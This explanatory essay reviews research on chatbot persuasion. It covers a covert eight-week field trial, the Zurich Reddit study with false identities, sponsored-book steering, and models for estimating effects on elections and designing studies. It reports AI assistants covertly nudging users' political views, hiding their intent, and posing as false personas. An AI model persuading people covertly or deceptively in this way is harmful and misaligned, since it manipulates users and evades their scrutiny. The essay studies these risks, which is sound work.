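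Even the complete table would not separate the effect of trust from that of repeated argument, because people who hear a case ten times also get to know the chatbot that makes it. Separating the two would require another group, whose chatbot stays neutral for nine conversations and argues for free buses only in the tenth. A single argument from an unfamiliar chatbot raises support by 6 points. If the rise in this group exceeded the rise after ten neutral conversations by more than that, familiarity with the chatbot would have made the argument more persuasive.

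## An eight-week field experiment with covert persuasion

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could do something similar more quietly by instructing a widely used chatbot to nudge people toward an opinion whenever a conversation allows. In summer 2026, they gave such an instruction to an assistant that thousands of people were using for everyday tasks.

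### A purpose-built assistant

The researchers built their own assistant so they could control its instructions. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. People who already used another chatbot could ask that chatbot to write a document describing their preferences, which the new assistant then used.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to use the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

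On August 4, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- 1,422 people got a covertly persuasive assistant for eight weeks. It argued against their existing view of universal basic income when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people, the control group, kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey a chatbot argued openly against their view of basic income. The other two groups talked with that chatbot about something apolitical.

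All participants chose their own subjects and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. Supporters of the policy heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it, while 99 neutral people were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other.

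Under the covert instruction, the assistant was to keep its argument short, make it no more than once in a conversation and leave the subject alone if it didn't fit. A second model checked each addition, and if a closing paragraph about basic income seemed forced, the software deleted it before the participant saw the reply.

### How often the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about basic income. When they tested the instruction by replaying 100 opening messages from the first weeks, the assistant raised the subject 30% of the time when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against it. In live use, it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Participants had about 65 conversations each, so on average they encountered the subject about twice in eight weeks. The first month's paid tasks had included researching economic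 data, which may have given the assistant more openings than people's own questions did.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of the assistant's daily news digest on September 9, and a week later they added suggestions for conversations about economics and personal finance. All three groups got both changes, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject, whereas the figure would have been about 40% at the earlier pace.

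The assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for or against it. According to a classifier, 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for its assigned side, compared with less than 1% of the other participants. Arguments against basic income were harder to work into conversations, and the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before raising doubts.

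### The effect on opinions

The table compares eight weeks of covert persuasion with one open conversation. The first three rows show movement toward the side the AI argued, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The last two show how much more strongly people felt that the assistant was biased or was persuading them than the control group felt about the same assistant.

| Outcome | Eight weeks, covert | One open conversation |
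|---|---|---|
| Opinion, average of three questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me" (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased" (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which looks only for movement in the intended direction. On the usual two-sided test it would be borderline. The trial is therefore weak evidence that covert persuasion had any effect, but strong evidence that it had much less effect than one open conversation.

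The covert assistant seemed to move opponents of basic income more than supporters (0.057 SD versus 0.022), while the open conversation moved supporters more (0.42 SD versus 0.22). Supporters were therefore not harder to persuade in general, but the covert assistant had fewer chances to argue against the policy.

One of the three questions also appeared in seven weekly surveys. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and showed no upward trend. These surveys were a weak test of whether the effects of repeated remarks accumulate, because nearly half of the people who ever encountered the subject did so for the first time in the last three weeks.

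Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. This implies an effect of 0.068 SD on those who heard it, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Even the upper end is well below the effect of the open conversation.

### What the trial could have missed

The standard error of the covert effect was 0.018 SD, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.05 SD at 80% power. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect of the size it found, 0.034 SD. If that is the true effect, an identical trial would have about a 60% chance of a significant result with a one-sided test and a 47% chance with a two-sided one. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 5,600 respondents instead of 2,566. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers and other characteristics removed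 roughly four fifths of the variance. Without that adjustment, the standard error would have been more than twice as large, at about 0.04 SD.

Low statistical power matters more for the trial's test of whether a larger dose had a larger effect. To avoid selection bias, the researchers replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks under the covert instruction and counted how often the assistant brought up basic income. The count predicted how many openings each person would later provide, and they could calculate it the same way for all three groups.

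The prediction worked, in that people in the third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 conversations containing the assigned argument, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But opinions moved no further among people with more predicted openings. Each additional standard deviation of predicted openings changed the effect by −0.003 SD (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

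Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the messages themselves were weak. However, the test could not have detected the difference we would expect if each conversation had the same effect. An average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person produced an effect of 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. The top third had about one more conversation than the bottom third, so its effect should have been about 0.03 SD larger. The standard error for a difference between two thirds of the sample is about 0.044 SD, so the minimum detectable difference is about 0.12 SD. The result would probably have looked much the same whether or not additional conversations increased the effect.

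### A pilot about social media

In the weeks before the main trial, the researchers tested a persuasive instruction on the same platform. From July 21 to 29, they randomly assigned the 4,423 people who had enrolled to one of two versions of the assistant. If social media came up, one version argued that it is good for mental health and the other gave a balanced account. Participants didn't know about these instructions, but the researchers paid them to discuss social media, so the topic didn't have to come up by chance.

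People who had the one-sided version moved 0.17 SD toward its position, compared with people who had the balanced one. The change came mainly from two of the five questions. This group became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people, and less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

The researchers asked the same questions six more times, which most persuasion studies don't do. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. About 58% of the initial effect remained after three weeks and about 40% over the following month. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, which is too large to show whether the effect faded at a constant rate or quickly at first and then slowly.

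The pilot shows that an assistant with a hidden aim can change opinions when the conversation is certain to take place. It can't show how much of the difference from the main trial was due to that certainty, because the assistant's instruction was also more forceful in the pilot. The assistant did not have to keep to one brief remark, and it favored supportive sources when it searched the web. The researchers also did not preregister the pilot's analysis.

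### What users noticed

In the main trial, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. All four differences were barely significant after correcting for the number of questions.

Relative to its effect on opinion, covert persuasion was not much harder to notice than open persuasion. Its effect on opinion was about a tenth of the open conversation's, and its effect on people's sense that the AI was trying to persuade them was about a twelfth. The comparison is rough because one group rated an assistant it had used for months and the other rated a single conversation.

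Neither trust in the assistant nor use of it fell measurably. The covert group sent an average of four fewer messages per person, with a confidence interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. But the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week, which gave even dissatisfied participants a reason to stay. It is therefore hard to infer whether users of a commercial assistant would leave.

Suspicion could also make the arguments less effective. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot talked people out of fewer misconceptions if they had been warned that it was politically biased. That warning was explicit, though, while participants in the eight-week trial had only their own impressions.

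### Why the effect was so small

The models could persuade people about basic income. In open conversations with 1,000 people from Prolific before the trial, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD.

Rarity is the simplest explanation, and it accounts for part of the gap. If everyone who heard the covert argument because of their assignment had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so rarity cut the effect roughly in half and something else reduced it by another factor of five.

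The covert assistant probably persuaded people less in part because it said less about basic income, typically 54 words at a time compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who heard the assigned argument heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, which would come to nearly 150 words. That is over two thirds as many as in the open conversation, yet their views moved only a fifth as far. A few sentences at the end of an answer about household budgets may persuade less than the same number of words in a debate, where people state their objections and get a reply.

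Part of the tenfold difference also seems to come from timing. The final survey measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by then. If the open conversation's effect had faded as the effect in the social-media pilot did, it would have been about 0.21 SD after three weeks. An unplanned analysis also suggests that the effect of the covert remarks faded. The effect on the exposed was 0.14 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.09 SD when the researchers extended the window to seven days. They warn against a causal reading because the groups depend on what people chose to discuss.

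The restrained instruction may have mattered more than a shortage of openings. According to another classifier, participants had about 18 conversations each in which something they wrote could have led the assistant to raise basic income. The assistant raised it in only 11% of them. With a less restrained instruction, it could have argued its case several times as often, at least on this issue. There would have been fewer openings on some other issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

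A more openly persuasive assistant would probably also have annoyed users more. The researchers took 437 user messages that the assistant had answered with a covert argument and generated a new reply to each under an openly persuasive instruction. They then scored both replies with a reward model, trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher on average, and 0.76 SD higher when the new reply also brought up basic income. No user saw the new replies, so these scores only predict what users would have preferred.

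Simon argued that winning people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder. The trial supports the first claim better than the second. Once people were paying attention, a single open conversation easily changed their existing views, though probably few of them felt strongly about basic income.

### How far the conclusion extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. A company that wanted larger effects would have to make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. Outsiders could also detect this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. The researchers don't consider the risk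 negligible, since even a small effect could matter in a close election.

This conclusion rests on one restrained instruction about one issue. The trial favored the assistant because the policy was unfamiliar and appealed to people in both parties, the researchers paid participants to keep talking, and they changed the platform to create openings for persuasion. It also worked against the assistant because nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and participants had joined the study knowing they might encounter persuasive information.

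The group that had an open conversation with the assistant had only one, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if people willingly debated the same issue with it every week. Participants had used their assistant for a month when the persuasion began, so the trial also didn't test an assistant with years of memory. A longer relationship might give an assistant more information to use, since people in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues disclosed more as the sessions went on. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who already trusted the assistant (0.060 SD, against 0.021 among the rest), but a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

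It is also unknown how long the effects of either kind of persuasion about basic income last. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the final one, but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. Canceling saved money, and they would have struggled to detect that effect again. But it also meant they couldn't measure how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted, which would have made the comparison between the two fairer.

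A more basic objection is that the assistant only added remarks to answers about other things, whereas a company could bias the answers themselves. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people had asked the chatbot for a recommendation, so it didn't need to change the subject. It steered many of them to sponsored books even when instructed to hide its intentions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered participants a second chance to take $1 instead, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

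Older evidence from politics is similar. In the experiments reported in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot to help with political tasks, without knowing that some versions had a liberal or conservative bias. Their opinions and decisions moved toward the chatbot's bias even when it conflicted with their own party's side. However, the researchers assigned the tasks, so these experiments also guaranteed the chatbot a chance to influence people that it might rarely get in ordinary use.

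The eight-week trial is therefore most reassuring about unrequested political remarks and much less so about shopping, where people routinely ask for recommendations. Biased recommendations would also be harder for an auditor to catch than repeated mentions of basic income, because the auditor would need to know what an unbiased assistant would have recommended.

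## From an effect per conversation to an effect on a population

An election result depends on every voter, including the many who never discuss it with a chatbot. A rough estimate of how far chatbots move the whole electorate multiplies three quantities:

average shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect retained

Take a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, with 10 million voters, and assume that:

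- 1% of voters have one openly persuasive conversation about it.
- The conversation raises support by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation in the eight-week trial did.
- 40% of the effect lasts until the vote.

The average shift is 0.01 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.08 percentage points. Of the 100,000 people who have the conversation, 21,000 change sides and 8,400 still hold their new view when they vote. If all 8,400 would otherwise have voted no, the gap between the two sides changes by 16,800 votes, which would decide only a very close referendum.

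Frequency and personalization belong in the middle term. If f(n) is the effect of n conversations and personalization adds a share g, then

effect on those reached = f(n) × (1 + g).

Suppose the same 1% of voters have a conversation every month, 40% of the effect survives each month, and personalization adds 5% to the effect of each conversation. The effect right after each conversation levels off at about 37 points instead of 21, and the average shift across all voters is 0.15 points a month after the last conversation. Reaching twice as many people once would produce a slightly larger average shift. Repetition would matter more if effects fade as slowly as the ten-month follow-up suggests, but it can't convert more people than disagreed at the start.

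Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the result, so the one that varies most matters most. The table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example. The range for reach is an assumption, while the other two ranges come from experiments already described.

| Quantity | Low value | High value | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0.1% | 10% | 0.008 to 0.84 |
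| Effect on those reached | 3 points | 21 points | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Share retained | 15% | 57% | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Reach matters most here because it could plausibly differ by a factor of 100, compared with seven for the effect and four for retention.

The three quantities also depend on each other. The 21 points come from conversations in which the chatbot always argued against the person's view, but a campaign's chatbot would attract many people who already agree with the campaign. If those people made up 70% of its audience and only the other 30% could be converted, the average shift would fall to about 0.025 points.

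### How many people have the conversation

A chatbot can reach people when they bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

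These shares depend heavily on what counts as political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses Anthropic data from April and May 2026, with conversations sorted by main subject. Politics made up about half a percent of conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, which is about 0.015% of all conversations and close to Anthropic's figure for voting advice. Elections increase the political share, which rose by about 20% in eight states with May primaries relative to 22 states that voted later.

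A small share of conversations can involve a fairly large share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week, each with a 0.51% chance of being about an election, has a 5% chance of discussing an election at least once in a given week and a 34% chance over eight weeks. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in spring 2026 found that 3.0% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. If 4% of adults had ten conversations a week with it, about 1.4% of adults would discuss an election with it over eight weeks, close to the 1% in the example.

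The true figure for Claude is probably lower, because a minority of users likely have most of the political conversations. Velez and colleagues add that these users tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change. But Claude is only one of several widely used assistants, so the total for all of them could be much higher. Political conversations also don't always involve persuasion, such as when an assistant explains how to register to vote.

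A campaign can instead invite people to talk, but few accept. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid invitation from Chen and colleagues wrote at least two messages. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites a 2026 campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

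In surveys, people express more interest in taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 Americans and Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them to argue the opposite side of an issue they cared about. Respondents' average willingness to take part was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, whether the campaign used a person or a chatbot. But they rated chatbot outreach more than half a point less acceptable, and it made them more inclined to avoid campaigns in future and to think badly of the organization responsible.

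That resentment could cost a campaign votes among people who never have the conversation. In the referendum example, a loss of 0.085 points among the 99% who weren't persuaded would cancel the entire gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to an imagined encounter, not votes, so their results don't show whether such a loss would occur. If it did, a survey experiment on paid volunteers would miss it.

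### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues put a price on both steps of persuasion, getting a message to people and having them accept it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ share of exposed people lastingly persuaded

In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of each increase remained after five weeks. They assumed that a conversation outside the experiment would have the same 5-point lasting effect, but that a video shown as a YouTube advertisement would have only 1% of that effect.

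| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, on the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the advertisement is assumed to keep just 1% of its effect. That is the lowest guess from the 12 experts surveyed. At their median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and at just over 2% it would be cheaper than any of the chatbots. The 5-cent price is also high. It is based on what practitioners paid during the 2024 election, while Google's figures imply less than a cent.

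Chen and colleagues chose these assumptions to be conservative about advertising, and they acknowledge that the chatbot's effect may also be smaller outside a survey. If it also fell to 14% of its size in the survey, persuading a voter by chatbot would cost about $340 to $530. The effect would probably shrink less than that, since someone who writes back to a chatbot is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But the Meta estimates include conversations in which the user wrote only one message. With the $1 reward, requiring two messages raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

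Newer chatbots are also more persuasive. In the 2026 comparison on the same tuition policy, they raised support by 20 points on average instead of 13, which would cut these costs by about a third if the effects lasted equally well.

The effect on a population also depends on how many people have the conversation. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, an average shift of about 0.04 percentage points across those adults. A company that runs a popular assistant wouldn't need to recruit people this way, because its users already talk to the assistant.

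### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Psychologists encountered this gap in the 1950s. Experiments often found that a message changed many people's opinions, while surveys taken during real campaigns found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Carl Hovland, who had run many such experiments, argued in *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959) that both findings could be correct because the two methods study different situations.

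He considers exposure the most important difference. People in an experiment are all shown the message, while people outside it choose what to listen to, often messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions can change, present the message in a setting that makes it credible, and measure its effect soon afterwards. Surveys tend to cover issues that people care about deeply, and they reach people days or weeks later, after friends and family have had a chance to disagree.

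Each of these differences applies to AI persuasion and lowers a term in the formula. When people choose what they see, the share reached is smaller and much of the audience already agrees. The middle term depends on the issue, since chatbots moved opinions on psychedelic drugs much more than support for presidential candidates. The share retained falls over time. Another of Hovland's differences could work in the opposite direction, because surveys measure the effect of whole campaigns while an experiment usually tests a single message.

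A very persuasive message can therefore have less influence than a weak one that many more people see. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. For example, in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand combined survey experiments with data on what Facebook users saw. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more to discourage vaccination per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged stories, including accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reached far more people and had a much larger estimated total effect. The calculation uses the same kind of formula as the referendum example and has the same main weakness, because it assumes survey effects carry over to ordinary browsing.

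By the same reasoning, covert persuasion by a large provider matters more than its effect on each user suggests. In the eight-week trial, the covert assistant moved a hypothetical vote on basic income by 1 percentage point on average. If a third of voters used such an assistant, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.3 points, four times the shift in the referendum example. The 0.3-point estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.2 points. Still, a provider making brief remarks to millions of users could have more influence than a campaign having excellent conversations with a few.

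### The dispute over real-world influence

Simon, Tadepalli, and Velez and colleagues argue that experiments overstate what AI persuasion achieves in practice. Tadepalli looks for its effects in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

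This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. The 0.08-point shift the formula predicts would also be too small to detect in election results, given a four-point polling error. The results make a huge effect less likely but provide little evidence for or against a small one.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some of the operations Tadepalli describes used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures support the view that attention is scarce, although investigators may be less likely to catch operations that blend in well.

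Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, offers a best guess that AI is better at persuasion, including deception and relationship-building, than a typical person but worse than a typical professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what a model can do, since researchers face practical limits and ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore.

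The main example is a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post under false identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from that forum. The AI's false identities on Reddit included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

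The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people who don't know they are part of a study, using lies that an ethics board would normally forbid. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Reddit ranking depended on whether people said they had changed their minds, so the experiment doesn't show that the laboratory test underestimated the model by 20 percentile points. The ranking also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because an AI at the 98th percentile could change many more minds than other users do or only a few more. And everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment, much like a paid survey, barely tested whether an AI can get people's attention.

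Chen and colleagues also think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though the companionship studies haven't shown this. A determined company could also train its model to persuade.

AI use is growing as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, that some campaigns reportedly use AI to hold the conversations, and that people bring chatbots into public arguments on social media. They suspect that the long-term consequences of AI persuasion will depend on how often people talk with AI, since the effects of one conversation mostly fade. Growth may come more from the number of users than from greater interest in politics. Anthropic put election-related conversations at less than 1% of Claude's use in 2024, and the share was still about half a percent in September 2026.

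The two sides disagree less than it appears, because they mostly discuss different terms of the formula. Experiments can overstate how many people will have a persuasive conversation and still understate how much a trusted, well-trained assistant could change someone's mind in one. For unrequested persuasion on prominent political issues, the evidence favors the skeptics, since reach is low and views are often firm. Their case is weaker for obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where many voters have no firm opinion and little other information. Reach and effect could both be high among those voters, so multiplying the national averages of the two could underestimate how much they are persuaded.

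### What adding up individuals leaves out

The formula assumes that voters don't influence each other and that only one side is trying to persuade them. In a contested election, the effects of opposing campaigns partly cancel, so many people can change their minds while the result hardly moves. If supporters of the $1,500 payment reach 1% of voters and opponents reach 0.8%, with equally persuasive chatbots, the average shift falls from 0.08 points to less than 0.02.

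But equal access doesn't guarantee that the effects cancel. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises a similar doubt about much more capable systems with goals their developers didn't intend. A debate between two such AIs may not reveal the truth, and they may be unable to catch each other's lies.

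People also repeat arguments to each other. If everyone who changes their mind persuades s other people on average, and those people do the same, the total effect is 1 / (1 − s) times the direct one. If s is 0.2, the 8,400 votes in the example become 10,500. Conversations with friends can also undo an effect, as Hovland observed, and experiments that follow only the participants can't show whether friends spread effects more often than they undo them. An AI that also influenced a person's friends and news sources could have a larger effect than any single conversation suggests.

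The effect per conversation also leaves out the effect of whatever the chatbot replaces. Suppose a voter asks an assistant about the referendum instead of reading a campaign leaflet. If the assistant raises support by 5 points and the leaflet would have raised it by 4, the switch adds only 1 point. The switch could also reduce support if the leaflet would have been more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to accuracy. Some of the models they tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate claims, so whether voters end up better informed depends on both the model and the source it replaces.

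Finally, a few models now advise a great many people. When people get advice from thousands of friends, neighbors and local newspapers, the biases of those sources partly cancel. Suppose k independent sources have equally large audiences, and each moves its audience by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their average bias then has a standard deviation of 2 / √k points. With 10,000 sources it is 0.02 points, but with four it is 1 point, more than ten times the shift in the referendum example. Models trained on similar data may also lean the same way, in which case their biases would cancel even less. Such a shift can happen without anyone intending to persuade, and an individual user would find a lean of 1 point very hard to notice. Outside auditors have a better chance of detecting it, because they would have only four models to check and, as Velez and colleagues point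 out, a general political lean would show up in answers on many subjects.

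## Study designs that could capture persuasion in deployment

Measuring persuasion in deployment takes several study designs. Researchers can ensure that participants have persuasive conversations, but then they can't measure how often those conversations would otherwise happen. Without that step, they get few persuasive conversations to study.

| Design | What researchers randomize | What it estimates |
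|---|---|---|
| Crossed panel | Number of persuasive conversations and kind of personalization | Effect per exposure, repetition, gain from personalization, persistence |
| Provider holdout | Whether real users get a feature | Total effect of the feature on the users surveyed |
| Encouragement | An offer or reminder to use an assistant, or its memory | Effect on people who respond to the offer |
| Counts and audits | Nothing | Reach, frequency and what the assistant says |
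| Simulated listeners | Messages shown to a model | Which messages are worth testing on people |
| Randomized communities | Which towns or groups get a version | Direct effects plus influence between people |

### A panel that varies repetition and personalization

Suppose everyone in a panel talks with the same assistant for ten minutes a week for 12 weeks. Researchers randomly choose whether 0, 1, 4 or 12 of a person's conversations are open arguments about free buses, and the rest are about everyday subjects. They separately randomize whether the assistant has no information about the person, a profile from a questionnaire, or a memory of their earlier conversations. The four schedules and three kinds of personalization make 12 groups, or cells.

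Everyone has 12 conversations, so participants in every cell have the same time to get used to the assistant. The last argument always takes place in week 12, so surveys one, three and ten months later measure how much the effect has faded from the same starting point. Everyone fills in the questionnaire, even if their assistant never receives the answers, because filling it in could affect people. The assistant argues against each person's initial view, as in the eight-week trial.

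The table applies the usual power formula to this panel. The calculation assumes 80% power, cells of equal size, and earlier ratings that explain 80% of the variation in opinion, about as much as they did in the eight-week trial.

| Question | Assumed difference (SD) | People needed in the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| Does one persuasive conversation change opinions? | 0.36 | 100 |
| Do 12 conversations have more effect than four? | 0.10 | 1,250 |
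| Does memory add 20% to the effect of one conversation? | 0.072 | 2,400 |
| Does 15% of one conversation's effect remain after ten months? | 0.054 | 4,300 |
| Does memory add more after 12 persuasive conversations than after one? | 0.072 | 14,500 |
| Does memory add 5% to the effect of one conversation? | 0.018 | 38,700 |

A panel in which 6,000 people finish the 12 weeks, 500 per cell, could answer the first three questions, but the fourth is borderline. If 31% of participants skipped the last survey, as in the ten-month follow-up described earlier, about 4,100 would remain. Earlier ratings also predict opinions less well after ten months. If those ratings explained only 65% of the variation, every number in the table would rise by 75%.

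The two estimates of what memory adds to a conversation average over everyone who had at least one argument. They assume that memory has no effect on opinions about buses unless the assistant argues about them. Researchers could check this assumption with the people who had no arguments, but subtracting any effect they found would raise the 2,400 to about 9,700.

The fifth question needs so many people because it compares the gain from memory in two schedules. A smaller study could answer it with 4,840 people by using only four cells (one or 12 arguments, each with or without memory). That study couldn't measure the total effect of persuasion, because everyone would hear at least one argument.

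Paying participants would cost about $110 each. Twelve 15-minute sessions and a 26-minute questionnaire would cost about $69 at $20 an hour, the rate in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Six earlier surveys at $2 each and three follow-ups at $10 each, the rates that Velez and colleagues paid, would add $42. For 6,000 people, the total is about $660,000, before platform fees and payments to people who drop out. Detecting a 5% gain from memory would cost over $4 million.

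Even with that budget, people who hear 12 arguments about buses may quit more often than people who hear one, so researchers would have to keep surveying those who stop talking to the assistant. The schedules also differ in spacing, because four arguments in 12 weeks are three weeks apart, while 12 are one week apart. To separate the effect of number from that of spacing, researchers would need another group that hears four arguments in the last four weeks.

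The results would also depend on the model and the issue. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the model, the conversation format and the subject area together explained 82% of the variation between studies, although the analysis included only 12 estimates. Randomly assigning people to one of several issues and models would make the average result apply more widely, but the estimates for each issue and model would be less precise.

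Volunteers also differ from the public. In the eight-week trial, 83% of the people randomized had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the same states, and 52% were Democrats, compared with 39%. Weighting can correct for such differences but not for whatever makes someone willing to talk to a research chatbot for three months.

### What participants have to know

Asking for consent can change the effect researchers want to measure. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents afterwards. If 50 in 100 people would otherwise have been persuaded, the exercise would reduce that to about 37. People learn much less from a sentence on a consent form, so its effect is probably smaller.

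Telling people nothing is worse. The researchers who had an AI argue under false identities on Reddit got their measurement but had to abandon the study after the backlash. Velez and colleagues compromised by telling participants in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, without naming the subject. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed their study as exempt from full review.

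Researchers could partly measure how much consent weakens persuasion by randomizing what the consent form discloses. All participants would read that the assistant may try to change their minds, and half would also read the subject, such as bus fares. The difference in persuasion between the two groups would show the effect of naming the subject. It would not show how much the assistant persuades people who get no warning, and an ethical study is unlikely to include them.

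Debriefing is harder to fit into a study that lasts for months. Akbulut and colleagues ended their manipulation experiments with a video, written information and a quiz that participants had to complete. A debriefing that works undoes some of the persuasion, so later surveys can't measure how long the effect would have lasted. But if researchers wait ten months to debrief participants, they may in the meantime act on what the chatbot told them. The delay might be acceptable if the chatbot made an accurate argument about bus fares, but not if it made a false claim about vaccines.

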